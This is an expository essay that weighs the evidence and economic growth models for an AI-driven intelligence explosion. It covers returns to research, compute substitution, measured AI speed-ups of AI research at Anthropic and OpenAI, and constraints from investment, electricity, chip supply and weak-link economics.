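LeCun's other main claim, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is that intelligent machines need a "world model" that predicts the consequences of their actions, and that predicting text is a poor way to get one. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics tests, which is some evidence against him. A machine's ability to write proofs and produce files for freelance jobs is little guide to how well it would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

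The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and badly on others. He recommended combining them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The new constructions in the 2026 proofs are hard to reconcile with a strong version of his criticism. His recommendation has held up better, since using Lean to check proofs written by a language model is one such combination.

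AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system that becomes excellent at chess after millions of games may not be very intelligent. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve from a few examples, and for years AI systems did badly on it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet and his colleagues have since made harder versions, including interactive games without instructions.

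The high ARC scores show that these systems can solve such puzzles, but they don't refute Chollet's point about efficiency. Models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This inefficiency matters little in mathematics, where a computer can generate and check as many exercises as developers want, but it could matter a great deal in work that provides few examples, such as running a company for ten years.

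The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related criticism in 2025. Companies usually stop updating a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Patel argued that this makes models much less useful than their raw ability suggests, because employees are valuable largely for what they learn on the job. He compared working with such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

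Models can accomplish a good deal with notes. Alpöge and Claude built their argument over about six weeks, although Alpöge was there to keep track of it. Companies also release improved models every few months. But neither the Remote Labor Index nor METR's tests measure whether an agent improves at a particular job over a year, so this criticism remains largely untested.

### How close is this to superintelligence?

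Machines can make original discoveries, and their errors need not ruin a long chain of reasoning, despite claims to the contrary. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem as a reason to take superintelligence seriously. He complains that people now replace each test with a harder one as soon as AI passes it.

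The complaint is fair against anyone who said that AI would never solve such problems. But passing a test does not establish superintelligence if the test measures less than people thought. People used to assume that a mind able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also do easier intellectual work, because any human who could prove it could. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacles.

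Success in many separate fields is also weaker evidence than it looks. The standard for superintelligence is the most capable humans, but the diagnosis study compared AI with generalists, and the Remote Labor Index measures only whether work is acceptable. A long project also requires many abilities together. If an AI system is far better than any human at nine stages of a ten-stage project but succeeds at the tenth only 40% of the time, the project will fail at least 60% of the time unless a person takes over that stage.

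## Would smarter machines go on producing smarter machines?

AI research is a long project in which someone has to choose questions, design and run experiments, write code and interpret the results. Chalmers assumed that once machines do all this better than people, each new generation of machines will be at least as large an improvement as the previous one, but he had only suggestive evidence for this. Economists can partly test the assumption against data using their models of innovation.

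AI already helps to improve AI in a modest way. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model. It found better algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. A single gain of that size makes little difference. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to another that is at least as large and arrives sooner.

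Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this could happen through better software alone, without new chips. They count training methods, data and the tools that surround a model as software. In their simplest example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two automated researchers.

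If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18) but the number of researchers only doubles each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of them would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty only in the second, explosive case.

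### The growth model

Economists express the same idea as an equation. A is the level of software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- λ measures the gain from more researchers. Doubling the research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software doubles, the growth rate that a given effort can produce falls by a factor of 2^β.

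Once AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. If they are equal, software doubles at regular intervals. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. An explosion requires r greater than 1.

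Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and in the model A becomes infinite after about 46 months. At λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

| Months since AI took over the research | Improvement at λ = 0.8 | Improvement at λ = 1 | Improvement at λ = 1.2 |
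|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.7 times | 4 times | 4.5 times |
| 24 | 10 times | 16 times | 38 times |
| 36 | 24 times | 64 times | 1,800 times |
| 45 | 42 times | 181 times | 48 million times |

After a year, the explosive case is only about a fifth ahead of the case that dies away, so anyone living through that year would need very precise measurements to tell which case they were in.

A value of 1.2 for λ makes the arithmetic easy but is probably too high. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter." Although r determines whether growth accelerates, how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If the same r of 1.2 came from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, each doubling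 would take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the model would diverge after about 90 months instead of 46.

No real process diverges, so an equation that gives an infinite result has stopped applying. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population growth, and it implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

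Software has limits too. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approaches the best possible, r must fall towards zero. The important question is how much software can improve before that happens.

Eth and Davidson think there is a lot of room for improvement. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, while companies were already using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models in early 2025. If that estimate is right, matching the brain's efficiency at learning would be roughly a hundredfold gain. In the example above, that gain takes about 28 months at λ = 1.2 and 61 months at λ = 0.8. If efficiency can improve no further than that, whether r is above or below 1 changes the date by less than three years.

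### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

In most fields that economists have studied, ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.

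Thorstad reports that the best-known study of the trend, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up with Moore's Law only by enormously increasing its research effort. Thorstad sees this as evidence that self-improving AI would slow down in the same way.

In the growth model, though, the same figures seem to favor an explosion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was around 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but a research workforce that grew as fast as output would easily have made up for it.

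Davidson's own estimates are similar, at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They are probably somewhat too high, because some of the gains attributed to formal research came from factory experience and larger production runs. Neither figure covers software, which an explosion on fixed chips depends on.

For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared growth in efficiency in several areas of computing with growth in research effort in those areas. In image recognition, for instance, it measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Eth and Davidson added a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general.

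| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its r is likely between 0.8 and 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite preliminary work by Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models. They think these figures leave out a lot of progress. Techniques applied after training, such as giving a model tools, multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Counting new abilities, and not just the same abilities achieved with less compute, might double it again. Their best guess for r is between about 1 and 4.

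That seems a reasonable reading of the data, but the two adjustments are guesses, and without them the range for image recognition runs from below 1 to above it. The image-recognition estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, while the loop depends partly on the cost of running it.

Progress could be fast by ordinary standards even if r were somewhat below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, which they think is roughly how fast the leading AI systems were improving when they wrote. Progress would slow in later years, but the machines would be very capable by then.

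A more serious problem with all these estimates is that researchers' computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from the extra chips. If so, adding automated researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than the estimates imply.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need compute, or processing power, to test their ideas. A company with a million automated researchers and no additional chips could think of many more experiments but could not run many more of the same size. How much this would slow it down depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ). Plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the shortage of compute limits progress however much labour is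 added.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research, and a company multiplies its labour by 100 while its chips stay the same. If σ is 2, its research effort increases about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort doesn't quite double, and even an infinite workforce could only double it.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an explosion on fixed chips:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simple model.
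- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to the weight of labour in research. If that weight is one half, r must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition, that ideas get easier to find, is implausible because it would let a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion without any help from AI. If σ were below 1, compute would therefore almost certainly stop a software explosion.

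To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more strongly companies should have shifted towards it. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

When they measured the research input as raw compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. They then measured it as the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean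 that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers from the same data, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The choice depends on whether research needs experiments on the scale of the newest models or whether smaller ones will do. The data also have a weakness that particularly affects the experiments version. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and they applied the same ratio to every company in every year. That effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

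The more optimistic result is not very robust either. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value. They describe their estimates as qualitatively similar across such checks, but compute would block an explosion at 0.89 and not at 2.58.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A huge automated workforce could find mistakes before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. It could also concentrate on methods that need little compute.

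Reducing the computing power each experiment needs helps less than it seems to if the newest models keep growing. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size. If it instead uses the gain to build a model that is effectively twice as large, and research requires experiments near that size, it can run no more experiments than before. Choosing experiments carefully looks more promising, because a company that avoids nine wasted experiments out of ten in effect has ten times as many chips. But it can't repeat the gain once it has eliminated all the waste.

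People who run this research tend to stress compute. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that important progress in algorithms tends to accompany access to more compute, and that new algorithms are largely discovered on the way to larger systems. That supports the pessimistic estimate. Pachocki still expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and expects AI to improve the chips as well.

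Chips are one of several possible obstacles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run automated researchers and to train new models, and also considers shortages of data and human labour. Human labour matters for as long as AI can do only part of the work, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes progress that makes it cheaper to do the tasks AI can already do from progress that reduces the proportion of tasks only humans can do. The first kind brings less and less benefit if a human still has to approve every result.

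Companies are buying chips quickly, so the assumption of a fixed stock is stricter than reality. An intelligence explosion that needed more chips could still happen, but its pace would depend on factories and power stations.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his five objections is that ideas get harder to find. He adds that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will remain if machines replace human researchers, and that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. Both points are right, and β represents them in the growth model. But the automated workforce also grows over many rounds, so we can't tell from the decline alone which effect is larger.

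He also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Defenders of the hypothesis predict exponential or faster growth, sustained over several orders of magnitude, and few things in history have grown like that for long. It is fair to demand such evidence from anyone confident of an explosion, but the demand has less force against a more limited claim. Software that doubled every six months, at a constant rate, would improve a thousandfold in five years. Vinge's Singularity also requires only that machines become more intelligent than any human, which could happen with much less than a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

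Thorstad's third objection is about bottlenecks. If a process has ten equally long steps and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Thorstad thinks some steps in self-improvement, such as building factories and generating electricity, will be hard to speed up. The wider economy has similar bottlenecks.

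People can partly compensate for machines' limits by moving to the steps that machines can't do. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI handled 95% of research tasks, human researchers could put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%. This helps with tasks that more people can speed up, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a model to finish training. They regard training time as one of the two main obstacles, but reply that more efficient algorithms should also shorten training runs. A tenfold acceleration would be dramatic even if no greater one were possible.

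Physical constraints are a related worry. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes that improvements in AI will run into resource shortages and physical laws in the same way. They certainly will at some point. But AI computing kept growing after individual processors stopped getting faster, data centres are still far from Landauer's limit, and software can improve without smaller transistors.

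Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Vinge's half-serious law of software had the same form.

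This objection has a problem, which is that the result depends on the units. Chess Elo ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by measuring software by its effect on research. They count a new ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the software would.

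The objection still has important force. Whitfill and Wu note that explosive growth in software implies at least explosive growth in the number of AI systems a company can run. It implies explosive growth in their intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising, without limit, as the effective amount of training increases. An explosion might therefore produce a vast population of researchers only somewhat better than the best humans. Together they would transform science, but each might fall well short of what Chalmers calls AI++.

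Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticises particular arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

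Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the speed of progress equals the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. To get explosive growth, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His example was Moore's Law, which he suggested roughly constant effort might have produced. Bloom and his colleagues found that the effort was far from constant, so the example fails. But the assumption is less extravagant than it sounds, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed amount of extra intelligence, and this can fall even while each doubling takes more effort than the last. In Eth and Davidson's example of explosive growth, the second doubling takes 3 papers instead of 2, but it adds twice as much.

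### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May. Before February 2025 the share had been in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

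Anthropic asks each new model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results are good evidence that Claude is excellent at one well-defined part of research. Anthropic cautions that they don't represent the speed-up in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

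The tests of judgement are less one-sided, and the models seem better at avoiding mistakes than at matching good decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

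In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

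OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its staff use AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work by mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

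Hours of running time are a poor measure of research. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. Even if an hour of an agent's work were as good as a person's, total labour would be only about four times what the staff supply alone, and progress would speed up by less than that if compute is scarce or researchers duplicate one another's work.

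Neither company's figures directly measure how much AI research as a whole has sped up. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk either way.

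People are not good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's controlled trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR has tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, according to METR's explanation quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. One developer quoted in METR (2026) compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. These refusals probably make the measured benefit too small, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse. Other developers run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure the time they spend on each task.

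The answer also depends on whether people are asked about the speed or the value of their work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about each separately. The median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people may use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building extra tools. They do these tasks much faster, but the results are worth less than their most important work.

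According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR said in August that a proper measurement would require an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI. Outside scrutiny has since increased, and METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October.

Company leaders make much stronger claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation. He can see unpublished data, and he made this claim while arguing for slower development. But AI companies benefit when investors believe that their products improve themselves. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, accused them of joining a "hype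 train".

Anthropic's account in June was more cautious than Amodei's. It described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction, or AI systems build their successors without people. Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to the second. Reviewing code had already become a bottleneck, because Claude wrote it faster than people could check it.

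We could not tell whether r is greater than 1 even if we knew the current speed-up exactly. A threefold speed-up in research from AI is a single gain, and an explosion depends on whether the resulting software speeds up research again by enough to offset the harder problems that remain. A better sign would be a steady fall in the time AI takes to double in ability. Anthropic notes that the length of task models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. The start of an explosion would look like this, but companies were also adding chips very quickly, which could have shortened the doubling time without any feedback from AI.

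## Could shortages of money, power or demand stop it?

If an intelligence explosion could not run on a fixed stock of chips, it would need a growing supply. Someone would have to pay for the new chips, make them and power them, and any of these steps could fail even if no one tried to stop AI.

### Investment and the risk of a bust

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on operations and investment than they take in. The International Energy Agency's slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show five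 technology companies investing more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

AI revenue has grown quickly, but from a much lower base than investment. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $2 billion in 2023. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon invested about $410 billion in 2025, though much of that also serves their other businesses.

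AI spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take the company's annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion. By comparison, Bank of America expects the entire world to spend $2.1 trillion on data centres in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026).

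Growth in compute will therefore slow even if investors stay enthusiastic. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the compute used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that took about six years after the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The forecast covers only training compute, and better software could make up for some of the slowdown.

A bust would be more abrupt. Railway shares in Britain lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned many of the lines Parliament had authorised. But the rail network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many telecommunications companies went bankrupt, having laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Other companies bought the fibre cheaply, and internet traffic kept growing.

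AI has also had busts. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s, and Thinking Machines, which hosted the workshop Vinge described, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Neural networks did not have their breakthrough in image recognition until 2012. It is hard to know how much of that delay came from a lack of money, because 1990s hardware was probably too weak anyway.

Economic forces can also take a technology out of use for decades. British Airways retired Concorde in 2003, and no airline offered supersonic flights for more than twenty years. Supersonic travel remained too expensive for most passengers. Railways and the internet, by contrast, survived their financial crashes because the assets still worked and people wanted the service at the lower price.

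AI looks more like those cases. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown that fast, the latest year's chips would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales then halved and owners retired no old chips, the total would still rise by 30% over the next year, compared with 150% if growth had continued.

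There are two reasons to expect a worse outcome. First, chips become obsolete within years, while rails and fibre last for decades, so a long slump would shrink the stock of useful chips. Second, OpenAI and Anthropic, which do much of the most advanced research, are among the companies most dependent on outside investors. A crash could break up their research teams even if Alphabet and Microsoft could keep paying for theirs. That would probably delay progress by years, but I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would apply again once someone resumed the work.

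### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that all data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

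Companies have announced much more than this. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). Running at full power all year, these sites would use about 440 terawatt-hours, which is 85% of the increase the IEA projects for all data centres. Many will presumably open late, run below capacity or never open. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than all users together now draw at peak, according to a Chinese report on the same study (东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026).

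The IEA attributes the gap to delays that can last for years. Builders have to wait for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and chip packaging.

A rough calculation shows how much these delays might matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If AI's electricity use also triples in five years, as the IEA expects, the computing it can power will grow about sixteenfold. Growth of 2.5 times a year would give nearly a hundredfold increase over the same period. The projection therefore implies a marked slowdown, but researchers would still have about sixteen times as much computing as they do now.

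Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It finds that the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. One reason to agree is that electricity is a small part of the cost. Colossus 2, which cost about $36 billion, would use roughly $600 million of electricity a year at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Its owner could pay three times the usual price, for generators on site or power from far away, without changing the economics very much. But even an owner willing to pay that much would have to wait for turbines if the manufacturers were already working at capacity.

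*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, considered power, chip production, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, would probably be possible by 2030. Power would be the first limit, followed by chip production. The study estimated what is technically feasible, and companies may not want to pay for training runs that large.

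Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts xAI's first Colossus data center, which was finished in 122 days, with Meta's planned Hyperion site. Hyperion will draw at least five times as much power and should take four to five years to build. As sites get larger, companies must commit money further in advance, before they know how much revenue the previous generation of models can generate.

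### Chips and Taiwan

A modern AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by advanced packaging so that data can move between them quickly. Making more processors therefore achieves little if packaging or memory is short. Better designs have eased this constraint somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, allowing for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

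The supply of chips depends on very few companies. Anthropic told US regulators in its IPO filing that much of its capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). The most important is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. The Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that a war over Taiwan would put the whole American AI industry at risk.

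Such a war would probably slow AI more than a stock-market crash would. A crash leaves the factories intact for other buyers to use. If TSMC's Taiwanese factories stopped, nobody could replace their output for years, at any price. China would suffer too, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research that found it more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

Existing data centres would keep running through a war in Taiwan, however. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where companies could continue their research on it. Whether this led to an intelligence explosion would depend on how well automated researchers can manage without extra compute, which is disputed.

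### The falling price of ability

A shortage of money or chips matters less if each chip can do more. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

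If that decline continued, a company that lost 90% of its budget could afford its old level of ability after about 11 months. The decline slows as a level of ability gets older, to about 4.7-fold a year after two years, and at that rate the company would need about 18 months.

This comparison is too favourable to AI in some ways. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies subsidise their users, so prices may have fallen further than costs. Subsidies could explain part of the decline, but hardly all of a 725-fold fall in the price of reaching the same test score. Another reader noted that open-ended work also requires retries and a person to approve the result, and those costs probably fall much more slowly.

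A more important limitation is that the figures describe only abilities AI already has. Reaching a new level usually takes expensive research and training, and the companies' continued spending helps make the old levels cheaper. A severe bust would therefore slow both progress to new levels and the fall in prices. But it probably wouldn't take away what people can already do with AI, which includes a good deal of AI research.

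### Weak links

Even if money and chips remain available and AI becomes extremely good at most work, many economists expect only a modest effect on growth for a long time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explain this with the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on services such as nursing, which need almost as much labour as before. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", tasks that economists call weak links.

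The size of the effect depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on s, the share of initial costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens to output if AI becomes infinitely productive at those tasks and nothing else changes:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a task's share of costs in place of its share of time. If tasks that make up half of costs become infinitely productive, output only doubles. If those tasks make up nine tenths of costs, output rises tenfold.

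| Share of initial costs that AI takes over | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (work at a computer) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which automating all the intellectual work people do at a computer would raise output by less than a fifth. They also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always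 require people.

The historical data behind these simulations are rather uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". The data are also almost entirely about machines that could not do research or design other machines.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with automation coming sooner than Jones is willing to consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that AI will be slow to get from the first important tasks to the last only if the last ones need far more compute and data. They nevertheless count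 slow automation among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth.

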